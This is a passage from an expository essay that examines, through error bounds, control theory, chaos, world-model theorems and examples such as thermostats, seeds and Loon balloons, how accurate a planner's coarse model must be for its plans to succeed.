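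Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to blocks of seven cells. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to assign two colours to such blocks, and they estimated that checking them all would take roughly 10²⁷ years. Their algorithm ruled out most of the possibilities early and finished on a laptop. This somewhat supports the idea that a more capable planner could find coarse descriptions that others miss. But the algorithm still found none for the same 16 rules, and nobody knows whether any exist. Many of the new descriptions it did find capture only the fact that some pattern never occurs.

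### Which of two endings?

A coarse description can be closed but impossible to use. If a system always ends up in one of two final states, we can group its microstates by the final state they lead to. Left alone, the system never moves from one group to the other, so this description is perfectly closed. But to use it, a planner must be able to tell which group the system is in now.

In 1983 Grebogi, McDonald, Ott and Yorke showed how hard this can be. *Basins of Attraction* (2025) describes their method. Choose a measurement error ε and take a large sample of starting points. A starting point is uncertain if another point within ε of it leads to the other final state. The share of starting points that are uncertain, f, follows the rule

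f(ε) ∝ ε^α

where α is the *uncertainty exponent*. It equals D − d, where D is the number of dimensions in the space of starting points and d is the dimension of the boundary between the two basins. A smooth boundary across a flat surface is a line, so α = 2 − 1 = 1, and measuring ten times more precisely makes the uncertain share ten times smaller. A *fractal* boundary has folds within folds at every scale, which can give it a dimension between one and two. In the 1983 example the dimension was about 1.8, so α was about 0.2. A tenfold gain in precision then reduces the uncertain share by a factor of only 10^0.2, or about 1.6.

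The table shows what this means for a planner who starts out uncertain about 40 per cent of the starting points (an invented figure).

| Measurement error | Uncertain share, smooth boundary (α = 1) | Uncertain share, fractal boundary (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0004% | 4% |

With the fractal boundary, measurements must be 100,000 times more precise to cut the uncertain share to a tenth. Some systems require even more precision. In a simulated pair of nerve cells, *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) found a boundary of dimension 3.82 in a four-dimensional space, which makes α about 0.18. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) reports an α of about 0.07 for another mathematical system. At that α, even halving the uncertain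 share requires measurements about 20,000 times more precise.

These systems are among the exceptions Heninger and Johnson had in mind when they conceded that coarse models can work for some kinds of chaos.

However, a small exponent doesn't make every starting point hard to predict. It measures how slowly the share of uncertain starting points falls as measurement improves, not how large that share is to begin with. If the boundary winds through a small part of the space, a planner that can choose where to start may be able to start far from it. *Basin entropy* (2016) also notes that the exponent alone does not capture all of a system's uncertainty.

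Staying away from the boundary may be difficult in a system with many parts. Yuanzhao Zhang and Steven Strogatz studied a ring of oscillators that can settle into many collective patterns. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021), they found that each basin resembles an octopus, with more than 99 per cent of its points in long, winding tentacles. Zhang's practical example of a system with several basins is the power grid, which may settle into normal operation or a blackout depending on how it starts. A planner who knows of a safe state near the octopus's head can try to start there, but a random starting point is far more likely to be in a tentacle.

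### Averages, ties and thresholds

According to *Prediction* (2010), the path of each molecule in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The room's temperature is still predictable because it averages over an enormous number of molecules. If n independent parts each have a chance p of doing something, the number that do it is usually within about √(np(1 − p)) of np. For 1,000 seeds that each have a 0.3 chance of germinating, that is 300 give or take 14, a variation of about 5 per cent. For a million seeds, the variation is only about 0.15 per cent.

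Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't fix a model that leaves out something important. If half of a million seeds germinate quickly and half slowly, about 175,000 will still be ungerminated after ten days, while the coarse model predicts 28,000. Averaging also works poorly when the parts aren't independent, since one frost can kill every seed in the tray. Averaging supports closure best when the parts are interchangeable or when, like colliding molecules, they change roles so quickly that their differences don't last.

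A single wide basin of attraction also makes prediction easier, because the system ends up in the same state from many starting points. A pendulum with friction comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts, so a planner can predict where it will stop even if its estimate of the starting point is badly wrong.

A close contest, however, can make a coarse outcome hard to predict with a coarse model. Suppose 1,000,001 people vote independently, and each has a 51 per cent chance of choosing candidate A. On average, A receives about 10,000 votes more than half. That is 20 times the typical random variation of 500 votes, so A is practically certain to win. If the chance is exactly 50 per cent, the result is a toss-up and a few votes may decide it. A poll accurate to within two percentage points couldn't distinguish the near-certain win from the toss-up. Real voters influence one another,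 so the true variation is larger and a safe lead has to be larger too.

Thresholds can make averages misleading even when chance plays no part. Suppose there are 100 banks, in an example adapted from one about riots by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. The first bank is insolvent. The second fails if one other bank has failed, the third if two have, and so on up to the hundredth, which fails if 99 have. All 100 fail. But if the second bank were slightly stronger, and failed only after two others had, the first bank would still fail and the rest would survive. The average number of failures needed to bring down a bank would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. A model that tracks only this average, to the nearest tenth, would predict the same outcome for both systems.

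A planner can't average over many people when the outcome depends on one person. Suppose a plan needs the approval of one official, who is equally likely to resemble a slow seed or a fast one. The chance of approval within ten attempts is 83 per cent, the same as for the tray. But the gardener can count on roughly 830 seedlings, whereas the planner either gets the approval or doesn't. The planner needs to know about this particular official, and knowing more about officials in general would not help much.

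The planner's choices partly determine how much these problems matter. A candidate can campaign until the lead is too large for a few votes to matter, and a planner may find a route that any of several officials could approve. Such options can make a coarse model good enough, provided that nobody else reacts to the plan.

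## How accurate must the model be for a plan to work?

A model can track the right variables and still get their probabilities slightly wrong. Suppose the planner in the bedroom assumes that the heater never breaks, when it has a 1 per cent chance of breaking each night. The mistake hardly matters tonight, but it matters a lot to a plan that relies on the heater all winter.

### One per cent a night

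The *total variation distance* between two forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The model gives a probability of zero to the heater breaking tonight, and the true probability is 1 per cent, so the distance is 1 per cent.

Suppose this distance is never more than e at any step, and take a plan of H steps. We can turn the model's forecast into the true one by replacing its probabilities with the real ones, one step at a time. Each replacement moves at most e of the probability somewhere else, so it changes the chance of ending in the target region G by at most e. After H replacements nothing of the model is left. Therefore

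|P_model(G) − P_true(G)| ≤ H × e

If the model's error per step, e, is 1 per cent, the predicted chance of success is wrong by at most 20 percentage points after 20 steps. After 100 steps the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee an error of at most 5 points over 100 steps, e would have to be no more than 0.05 per cent. A planner can't avoid this by treating a year as one step instead of 365, because a forecast for a year is usually less accurate than a forecast for a day.

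Adding up the errors like this counts some of them twice, since a heater that has broken can't break again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the predicted and true distributions still overlap. At least 1 − e of the overlap survives each step, so the error after H steps is at most

1 − (1 − e)^H

If e is 1 per cent, the gap between the predicted and true chances of success can reach about 18 percentage points after 20 steps and 63 after 100. A plan that looks certain to succeed over 100 steps could have a true chance as low as 37 per cent. The gap is exactly this large for the heater if nobody ever repairs it, so no general bound on the gap can be smaller.

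Planners also have to choose between plans, and the resulting loss can be twice the error in a single forecast. If each forecast may be off by 18 points, the forecast for a poor plan might be 18 points too high and the forecast for the best plan 18 points too low. The planner could then pick a plan 36 points worse than the best one.

These bounds are close relatives of the *simulation lemma*, a basic result in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act from rewards. Here the planner collects a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1 called the discount factor. A planner with γ = 0.99 looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps ahead and can collect at most 100 in total. If the model gets the rewards right and only the probabilities wrong, the lemma limits the error in a plan's predicted total to

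γe / (1 − γ)²

With e at 1 per cent and γ at 0.99, the lemma's bound is 99 out of a possible 100. Lobel and Parr's tighter version lowers it to about 50. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the lemma's bound grows with the square of the horizon. A longer horizon makes each later reward less certain and also adds more rewards to get wrong. As a share of the most the planner could collect, the bound grows only in proportion to the horizon, much like H × e.

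All this assumes that e holds everywhere, but a model fitted to data is usually most accurate about the situations in the data. For this case, the survey gives a second version of the lemma, whose bound has one term for the model's error on the data and another for how far the plan departs from the behaviour that produced the data. The second term loosens the bound for a plan to do something nobody has tried, even if the model has been very accurate so far.

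### When errors die out

Suppose that whenever the heater is broken, a landlord has a 50 per cent chance of fixing it the next day, and that the model includes this chance correctly. Its only mistake is still to assume that a working heater never breaks. The error in its forecast now levels off at about 2 percentage points and is no larger after 100 nights than after 20. The model is just as wrong at each step as before, but a broken heater soon returns to the working state that the model predicted.

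The same thing happens with temperatures. If two bedrooms have the same heater setting and the same weather, and one starts 1 °C warmer, the gap is 0.9 °C after an hour and 0.35 °C after ten, because each room loses a tenth of its excess heat every hour. Let k be the factor by which a gap changes at each step, here 0.9, and let b be the new error that the model adds. After H steps the total error is at most

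b × (1 + k + k² + … + k^(H−1))

When k is below 1, this sum never exceeds b/(1 − k). A model that misjudges the heater by 0.1 °C every hour will therefore never be off by more than 1 °C, and an open-loop plan that aims for 20 °C would keep the temperature between 19 and 21 °C indefinitely. When k is 1, the errors add up, and on the pinball table, where k is at least 5, they grow exponentially. Lobel and Parr mention a 2018 result by Asadi, Misra and Littman that bounds the error by a similar sum, for models with a limit on how fast nearby states can separate.

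The H × e bound holds even in pinball, where errors multiply instead of adding up, because total variation distance ignores how near a miss was. If the model predicts an exact position an atom's width to the left of where the ball really goes, the prediction and the outcome don't overlap, and e is 100 per cent from the first bounce. For quantities such as position and temperature, k and b are more informative.

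The bounds can also be far too pessimistic. The gardener's model was wrong by 20 percentage points about every seed's daily chance of germinating, so e is 20 per cent. Over ten days the tighter bound allows an error of 89 points, but the actual error for the tray was 14. When the bound is large, we can't tell from the size of the model's errors alone whether a plan will work. We also need to know whether the world tends to undo those errors. A shop that orders too much bread can order less the next day, but a bankruptcy or a war is harder to reverse, as in the example of the heater without a landlord.

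### Merging states that call for the same action

So far we have assumed that the model has the right states and slightly wrong probabilities. A coarse model also merges states that differ. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) calculates how much reward a planner can lose by merging them.

They start from the value of an action in a state, which is the total discounted reward that a planner can expect if it takes that action now and acts perfectly afterwards. Suppose we merge two states only if every action has nearly the same value in both, with a difference of at most ε. A planner that finds the best plan for the merged states and follows it in the real world then loses at most

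2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof has three steps. Merging shifts the estimated value of each action by at most ε/(1 − γ). Choosing by these estimates can lose up to twice that amount per choice, because the estimate may be too low for the best action and too high for another. Adding up the discounted losses from every later choice multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. If γ rises to 0.99, the bound becomes 200, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible loss is 100. The longer the planner looks ahead, the more alike two states must be before it can safely treat them as one.

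Two very different states can pass this test as long as their differences don't affect what the planner should do. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, the planner moves around a grid ten squares high and four wide and gets a reward only at the top. All the squares in a row are equally good, so the planner can treat each row as one state and work with 10 states instead of 40 without losing any reward.

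Abel and colleagues also tested a simulated taxi problem with 626 states, in which the planner has to deliver passengers to their destinations. Mild merging did no harm, but performance dropped sharply once ε passed about 0.025. They attribute the drop to the task having a goal, because once the merged states leave out something essential, the taxi can't complete the job and earns nothing. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states and many nearly optimal plans, performance declined smoothly. A planner that either reaches its target region or doesn't is more like the taxi, so its performance may also drop sharply when its model is too coarse.

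Abel and colleagues built these descriptions by solving each problem in full detail, then using the solution to decide which states to merge. Their results show that good coarse descriptions exist, but a planner facing a problem too large to solve in detail would have to find one some other way. It could merge states that have similar rewards and lead to similar places, which it could judge without knowing the solution. Abel and colleagues give a bound for this method too, but the bound grows with the number of detailed states. With 100 of them, and ε and γ again at 0.01 and 0.9, it allows a loss of about 1,800, when the highest possible total reward is 10.

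### Predicting only what the plan needs

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) takes the idea of ignoring irrelevant detail further. It argues that a model doesn't have to predict the next state correctly, as long as the planner's value calculations come out the same as they would with a correct model.

Suppose the only reward is for ending in the target region, so each state has a score of 1 if it is in the region and 0 if it isn't. The average score after one more step is the chance of success with one step to go. If we use those chances as the new scores and repeat the calculation, we get the chance with two steps to go, and so on back to the start. Each round is a *Bellman update*. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of plans and a set of scores if they produce the same updates for all of them. A planner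 that uses only those plans and scores can use either model, even if the two differ in every other way.

Value equivalence makes the macrostate reply precise and supports it. A planner's model can be wrong about most of the world without making its plans worse, provided that it is right about how the plans under consideration affect the chance of success. Grimm and colleagues also prove that the usual method of fitting a model, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible, can miss a model that would have been perfect for planning. In their experiments on small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, models trained for value equivalence led to better plans than models trained in the usual way, and the advantage was greatest when the models had little capacity. Grimm and colleagues suggest that the same principle helps explain the success of the game-playing program MuZero.

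But a coarse target guarantees only that the first set of scores is coarse. For the tray of seeds, the first scores are 1 for "germinated" and 0 for "not yet germinated". After one update, an ungerminated seed scores 0.5 if it is fast and 0.1 if it is slow, so the scores now depend on a distinction that the target ignored. In the bedroom, the coarse model has closure, so updating the scores doesn't introduce any such distinction.

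The equivalence also holds only for the plans on the list. A gardener who has only ever watered the tray may have a model that is good for choosing between watering schedules but badly wrong about heating the greenhouse. Grimm and colleagues show that each additional plan or set of scores, if sufficiently different from the others, rules out more of the equivalent models, until only the true one remains. A planner can therefore tolerate the most error in its model when it has one target and a few familiar plans, and less as its targets and plans become more varied.

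### What competence requires

At the other extreme, an agent that can pursue almost any goal must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved this.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The probability that a given action in one state leads to another never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent's goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have.

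The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a faulty boiler starts 30 per cent of the time when the agent presses its button. We ask the agent to press the button 100 times and let it choose between two goals, "the boiler starts at most r times" and "the boiler starts more than r times". An ideal agent chooses "more than r" when r is 29 or less and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 30. We can work out from the switching point that the boiler starts about 30 per cent of the time, without looking inside the agent. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact.

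In this way one can recover the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3, this gives the following limits.

| Goal depth | Error if the agent does at least 90% as well as possible | Error if it does at least 10% as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 points | 65 points |
| 101 | 7 points | 20 points |
| 1,001 | 2 points | 6 points |
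| 10,001 | 0.7 points | 2 points |

How accurate an agent's model must be depends more on how many subgoals its goals have than on how often it succeeds. If an agent does at least a tenth as well as possible on goals with thousands of subgoals, it must have an accurate model, even if it usually fails.

Rare events are an exception. If an event happens once in a thousand attempts, an agent in the second row of the table that does 90 per cent as well as possible could misjudge its probability by half a percentage point, nearly five times the true figure. The agent might then behave as though the event never happened. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited skill or short horizons need to learn only the more common transitions.

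Agents that pursue only one-step goals are another exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices between such goals don't usefully narrow down the probabilities that the agent's actions will work. An agent that wants the boiler running in the next minute has to know that pressing the button is better than not pressing it, but not how often the button works. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) links this to an older claim that every good controller must be a model of what it controls. But for immediate control, always doing the same thing may be good enough.

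Doing reasonably well on *every* goal is a very strong requirement, and the agents that Richens and colleagues trained did not meet it. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals of every depth. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula. *What Capable Agents Must Know* has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only good average performance on a suitable set of goals. But a model that is accurate on average can still contain a serious mistake. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that, in the worst case, all the error in a recovered model can fall on one action in one state. A plan that depends on that action could fail even if the model is right about everything else.

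*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state and to agents that choose partly at random. An agent that chooses partly at random still needs a model, but the model one can recover from it is less exact.

These theorems show that broad competence implies an accurate model of the world. They don't show that an accurate model is enough for competence, since an agent might know how the world works and still plan badly or lack the means to act. They also don't show that reaching one particular target takes an accurate model of everything. Richens and colleagues conclude that where nobody can learn how the world works, nothing guarantees that an agent will succeed at long tasks in general. Critics of the macrostate reply could use this conclusion, but the reply is about a planner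 that has one coarse target and doesn't have to be good at everything.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) connects the two extremes by studying how many goals an agent must be able to evaluate before only one model of the world fits its estimates. Many different models fit equally well when there are too few goals, as Grimm and colleagues found, but enough goals leave only one, which is the true model if the estimates are exact.

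### An agent with only coarse goals

The bets in Richens and colleagues' proof are about single states. The agent has to return to exactly the same state, take the same action and count how often one particular state follows. An agent whose goals concern only macrostates would never face these bets, so the proof does not show that such an agent must know anything about microstates.

If the macrostates have closure, we can treat them as the states of a smaller world and apply the theorem to that. An agent that was good at long sequences of goals about the bedroom's temperature would need an accurate model of how temperature responds to the heater, but it would not need to know anything about molecules. So even in the strongest version of the macrostate reply, the agent needs more than a rough idea of how heating works.

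Without closure, the theorem no longer applies in this simple way, and the agent may have to use its memory instead. A seed that has not germinated after nine days has about a 99.5 per cent chance of being slow, so an agent that remembers how long each seed has been in the soil can predict much better than one that sees only today's tray. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that observe only their own history, so anything they know about their surroundings must be in their memory. The agent's goals can stay as coarse as before, but what it must remember depends on how the world behaves.

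An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt suggests how much this might involve. According to *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, it shows that an agent that can keep control of some outcome despite many kinds of disturbance must have learned what causes the outcome, what causes those causes, and so on. The temperature of a bedroom depends on little more than the heater, the walls, the window and the weather. "Who governs the country" is just as coarse a description, but its causes include the loyalty of the army, the price of bread and the health of the president, each of which has many causes of its own.

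## How much can feedback make up for a crude model?

Errors shrink toward zero when k, the factor by which an error is multiplied at each step, is below 1. The bedroom has a k of 0.9 without any intervention. A planner that measures the results of its actions and adjusts its next actions accordingly can lower k further, and can sometimes bring it below 1 in a system where errors would otherwise grow. It can then use a much cruder model than a planner that follows a fixed plan.

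### A heater weaker than the model assumes

Suppose the heater is 30 per cent weaker than in the planner's model. With the air outside at 2 °C, the model predicts that 45 per cent power will keep the room at 20 °C, which is 18 °C warmer than outdoors. If the planner sets the power to 45 per cent and never checks a thermometer (an open-loop plan), the room reaches only 14.6 °C. That is 12.6 °C warmer than outdoors, or 30 per cent less warming than intended.

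Now suppose a thermostat sets the power in proportion to the gap between its dial and the room temperature T:

u = 0.225 × (dial setting − T)

At full power, the heater in the model can keep the room 40 °C warmer than outdoors. Each degree the room is below the dial setting adds 0.225 of full power, which eventually warms the room by 40 × 0.225 = 9 °C. Engineers call this number the *loop gain*, L. The room temperature settles L/(1 + L) of the way from the outdoor temperature to the dial setting. With L at 9 this is nine tenths, so when it is 2 °C outdoors, a dial setting of 22 °C gives a room at 20 °C.

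With the weaker heater, L falls to 6.3 and the fraction falls to 6.3/7.3, or about 0.86, so the room settles at 19.3 °C. Feedback has reduced the effect of the weak heater from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent. The room is still between 19 and 21 °C, even though the planner never found out what was wrong.

### The costs of feedback

A loop gain of 99 would reduce the effect to 0.4 per cent, which suggests that a high enough gain would make the model almost irrelevant. But suppose the thermostat adjusts the heater once an hour. The room's distance from the temperature at which it would settle is then multiplied every hour by

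0.9 − L/10

At a loop gain of 9, this factor is zero, so the room settles within an hour if the heater has enough power. Above a gain of 19, the factor is below −1, and the thermostat overcorrects by more each time. At a gain of 20, a room that is 1 °C too cold is 1.1 °C too warm an hour later, and 1.21 °C too cold an hour after that.

Delay makes this worse. The table shows what happens if the thermostat acts on old readings.

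| Age of the reading | Highest stable loop gain | Effect of a 30 per cent weaker heater just below that gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 19 | 2% |
| One hour | 10 | 4% |
| Two hours | about 6.5 | 5% |

Feedback can turn a small model error into a large failure. With readings an hour old and a loop gain of 9, the room's temperature still settles, though slowly. But if the heater is 12 per cent stronger than the model assumes, the true loop gain is just over 10, and the temperature swings more and more widely until the heater reaches its limits. In the open-loop plan, the same heater would have made the room only about 2 °C too warm.

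Feedback also doesn't correct a faulty thermometer. If the thermostat reads 3 °C too high, it will keep the room 2.7 °C too cold, and a higher gain would bring that error closer to the full 3 °C. The heater's power limits what feedback can do, too. At full power, the weakened heater can keep the room at most 28 °C warmer than outdoors, so no thermostat can keep the room at 19 °C when it is below −9 °C outside.

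### Optimal for the wrong system

The planner could instead use its model to calculate the best possible controller, allowing for noise in the measurements. In 1978 the engineer John Doyle proved that a controller designed this way may have almost no tolerance for error in the model. He studied *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* controllers, which estimate a system's state by filtering noisy measurements and then choose the best action for that estimate. If the model is exactly right, no other controller has a lower average penalty for errors and effort combined.

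Engineers already knew that such a controller stays stable when it can observe the whole state directly, even if the device it operates is only slightly more than half as strong as the model assumes, or many times stronger. They did not know whether any such guarantee still held when the controller had to rely on a filter.

Doyle answered it with a system that has two state variables, one control and one noisy measurement. Let q be the weight that the designer puts on accuracy compared with effort, and let σ be the strength of random disturbances compared with the noise in the measurement. Define f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the device is m times as strong as the model assumes, the system is unstable whenever

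m > 1 + 1/(d × f)

When q and σ are both 1, a device 6 per cent stronger than expected is enough to make the system unstable. When both are 10,000, an excess of about 0.01 per cent is enough. Doyle's example is unstable without control, but he noted that stable systems with the same problem are easy to construct.

Not all feedback is fragile. Doyle concluded that designers have to check each controller's margin separately, and suggested designing the filter as if the system had more noise than it really does. The resulting controller performs slightly worse according to the model, but may tolerate larger errors in it. A planner that knows its model is crude has good reason to accept that tradeoff.

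### Enough responses and enough information

Even a perfectly designed controller needs enough different responses. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, called this the *law of requisite variety* in the 1950s. Suppose that any two disturbances lead to different outcomes when the controller responds to both in the same way. With D possible disturbances and R possible responses, the controller can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R.

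For example, suppose the outdoor temperature can take 32 values, one degree apart, and the heater has four settings. The bedroom will have at least 32/4 = 8 different temperatures over the winter. The target region of 19 to 21 °C contains only three whole-degree temperatures, so the heater would need at least 11 settings to always reach it. If the sleeper would accept anything from 16 to 23 °C, the heater would need only four, so a coarser target makes the planner's job easier here.

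The controller also has to know which setting to use. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, calculate how much observation can help. They measure uncertainty about a system's state by its *entropy* in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Their theorem, which also appears in the earlier *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, is

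ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

ΔH_closed is the reduction in uncertainty a controller achieves with feedback, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without it, and I is the information the controller gets from observing the system. Each bit of this information can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without looking, the switch's position is just as uncertain afterwards. If it looks first and flips the switch only when it is at 1, the switch always ends at 0, so one bit of observation removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor gives the wrong reading 11 per cent of the time, it provides only half a bit of information, so the controller can remove only half a bit of uncertainty.

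The term ΔH_open explains why some systems need little observation. In a bedroom, differences in starting temperature fade by themselves, so most of the uncertainty disappears without a thermometer. In a chaotic system, every available action may increase the uncertainty, in which case any reduction has to come from observation.

The theorem only covers how uncertain the outcome is, and a controller can reliably produce the wrong outcome. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) also points out that the bound is for a single step. The version for several steps is very weak, because it ignores the connection between earlier measurements and the present action.

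### Two or three bits per bounce

For control that continues indefinitely, the *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum flow of information. On the idealised pinball table, errors grow at least fivefold with every bounce. Suppose the player knows the ball's position to within an interval of width w. After the next bounce the interval is 5w wide. A measurement of R bits can distinguish 2^R cases, so at best it narrows the interval to 5w/2^R. To stop the uncertainty from growing, the player needs 2^R to be at least 5, which means

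R ≥ log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 bits per bounce

With only two bits per bounce, the uncertainty grows by a quarter each time, so 1 mm becomes more than 2 cm after 14 bounces. With three bits, the uncertainty shrinks by three eighths each time, so if a crude model adds a new error of b at every bounce, the uncertainty levels off at no more than 8b/3.

To predict 12 bounces in advance, the player would need about 28 extra bits of precision at the launch, which is why the original calculation required measuring to the width of an atom. A player who watches the ball needs the same 28 bits in total but gets them a few at a time. By the time each bit matters, the chaotic motion has magnified the difference enough to see. The player therefore never has to measure nearly that finely, and only needs a model that is accurate for one bounce.

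This assumes the player can nudge the ball between bounces. The theorem gives the minimum the player must observe, but a player who sees perfectly and can't touch the ball has no control over it. The nudges also have to come in time, because a correction that would have been 1 mm before a bounce is 5 mm after it. A player who reacts quickly can therefore manage with weaker nudges.

When several quantities are unstable, their required feedback rates add up. A system with 1,000 independent quantities whose errors each double every day requires at least 1,000 bits of feedback a day. A computer can process that much in far less than a second. In a government or an economy, it is harder to find out which quantities to observe and to get accurate readings before they are out of date.

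A controller may not have to track the whole chaotic system if its target is coarse. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) treats control as reducing uncertainty about the controlled state, and applies this to turbulent flow along a wall. The aim is to reduce drag, a single large-scale quantity, by acting on the flow at the wall.

### Small pushes in a chaotic system

In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tested feedback on a standard example of chaos, a system of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. When plotted, the system's path looks like the two wings of a butterfly. It loops around one wing for a while, then crosses to the other at times that are hard to predict. Miyoshi and Sun tried to keep the system on one wing.

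One simulation stood in for nature, and the controller could observe it only through noisy measurements. Every eight time steps, the controller combined the latest measurements with its earlier estimates and ran three slightly different forecasts. If any forecast crossed to the other wing, the controller gave the simulated system a small push at each of the next seven steps. It chose the direction of the push by comparing a forecast that crossed with one that didn't. Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials of 8,000 steps each, or more than 100 loops, for each combination of settings. A trial succeeded only if the system never crossed.

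Control worked well when the forecasts covered four loops and each push was slightly larger than 0.04 units, even if the controller could push only one of two suitable variables. A push of that size is about an eighth of the typical error in the controller's estimate of the state, and 3 per cent of the typical error in a single measurement. Random pushes were ineffective. Well-chosen pushes could be this small because the chaos that limits prediction also magnified their effects.

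Larger pushes did not always improve control. Many pushes were false alarms, given when the system would not have crossed anyway. Small false alarms did no harm, but some larger ones made control worse. Many small pushes failed to prevent the crossing that the controller had forecast. Yet when Miyoshi and Sun left out these small pushes, control became much less successful, because it depended on their combined effect.

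The experiment is good evidence that chaos doesn't rule out control, but it provides little evidence about crude models. The controller's forecasts used the same equations as the simulated system, so only its measurements were inaccurate. The controller also still needed to predict, and its success rates were very low when the forecasts covered fewer than two and a half loops, roughly the average time to a crossing. Feedback let it use forecasts of a few loops to keep the system on one wing for more than 100 loops.

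*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) extended the method to a larger chaotic system that the controller could observe only in part. Small pushes again worked, this time to avoid extreme events. Both experiments were computer simulations, and pushing the real air in the right place would be much harder than changing a number in a computer.

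### Balloons in uncertain winds

In a 2020 *Nature* study, Marc Bellemare and colleagues tested a controller outside a simulation. They worked with Loon, a company that used balloons to provide internet access from the stratosphere. A Loon balloon could steer only by rising or sinking to a height where the wind blew in a more useful direction. The target was to stay within 50 km of a chosen location.

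Candido (2020), Loon's chief technology officer, describes the tests in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The balloon could measure the wind only where it was and where it had just been, and forecasts for everywhere else were not always accurate. The team trained a neural network by trial and error over tens of millions of simulated flight hours. Osprey explains in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI* that the team added random variation to the historical wind data to prepare the network for inaccurate forecasts.

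In a first test over Peru in July 2019, the learned controller and StationSeeker, Loon's older system, each steered a balloon in the same area, and the learned controller's balloon stayed closer to the target. The main test, over the Pacific, lasted 39 days and covered nearly 3,000 flight hours with several balloons. According to Candido, the learned controller kept balloons within range more often than StationSeeker and used less power. StationSeeker tended to rush towards the target, overshoot and turn back, like a thermostat with too high a gain. The learned controller made gentler corrections and let balloons drift while they were within range.

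The balloons also show that a controller's success depends heavily on the actions available to it. It can't bring a balloon back if the wind blows away from the target at every height the balloon can reach. Osprey notes that success was limited by the winds available between 15 and 20 km up. The balloons needed winds in different directions at different heights, and near the equator such conditions last only for months at a time. Disturbances from higher latitudes probably helped during the Pacific test, so the same controller might do worse elsewhere.

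A later study, *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025), is more informative about crude models. It compared Loon's learned controller with one that plans using an explicit model. The planner sets a course for the next 12 hours, follows it for 72 minutes, then replans from the balloon's observed position. Over 10,000 simulated two-day flights, the planner kept the balloon within range 39.4 per cent of the time, versus 31.8 per cent for the learned controller.

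Pasetsky and colleagues then simplified the planner's model of the balloon. In the simplest version, temperature, volume and battery charge stayed constant, and a rough average replaced the detailed physics of how the balloon changes height. This planner did somewhat worse than the one with the full model but still beat the learned controller. Performance also improved steadily as the time between replans fell from nearly ten hours to 36 minutes, and the planner lost its advantage over the learned controller only at the longest interval.

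The planner also did better with a single column of winds corrected by recent measurements than with an uncorrected forecast of how the winds would vary across the region and over time. Planning further ahead helped only up to a point, since 24-hour plans did worse than 12-hour plans.

However, the planner treated its wind model as exact, and its advantage disappeared when forecast errors were about three times their usual size. The learned controller was less sensitive to these errors. Feedback made a simple model useful in these simulations, but it did not make success reliable. Even with normal forecast errors, the better controller left the balloon out of range about 60 per cent of the time.

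### How far ahead an adaptable planner needs to see

A planner that can adjust its course may have less use for distant forecasts. The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen study this in *Prediction* (2021). In their model, a decision-maker chooses a number X in every period, such as a tax rate or how much a firm produces. The best value of X for that period, θ, keeps changing. The loss in each period is

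½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − X_previous)²

The first part is the loss from being badly adapted to present conditions. The second is the loss from changing course, whose size α determines. In every period the decision-maker receives new forecasts of θ for all future periods, and the accuracy of each forecast depends on how far ahead its period is.

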